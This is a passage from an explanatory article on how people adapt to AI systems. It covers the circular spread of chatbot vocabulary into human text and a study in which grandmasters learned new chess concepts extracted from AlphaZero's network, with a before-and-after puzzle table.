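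Developers also train new models on text from people who have already picked up words from older models, so the influence is circular. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language no longer gives the models an independent reference point. Anyone measuring whether AI systems are becoming more like people therefore needs human data from before the systems were widely used. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the models had become more like people or people had become more like the models.

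### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Adopting a concept is harder to demonstrate than adopting a word, and the best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network. This agreement arose without communication with people, so a test of teaching has to use concepts that players don't already have.

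Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for such concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered, and looked for a direction in its internal space that consistently separated them. They counted a direction as a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to find the right moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also discarded directions that they could reconstruct at least as well from human games as from AlphaZero's own.

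Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles that required the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the opponent's king that let it sacrifice its queen several moves later for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster had missed this idea and chosen a more natural developing move.

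The new puzzles test shared concepts better than the training studies do, because players had to apply what they had learned to new positions. But the players may have learned something more general, such as to look for counterintuitive moves when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues consider this possible, although they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. They also call the study a proof of concept because it is small. Testing the grandmasters on new puzzles based on concepts they hadn't been taught, as well as those they had, would help separate the two explanations. If they improved just as much on the untaught concepts, they would have learned how AlphaZero tends to play but not the particular concepts.

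The grandmasters had a good reason to do all the adapting, since AlphaZero plays better chess than they do. A person who picks up the word "meticulous" from a chatbot gains nothing comparable. In both cases, people evidently adapted to the AI system, which did not have to learn anything from them.
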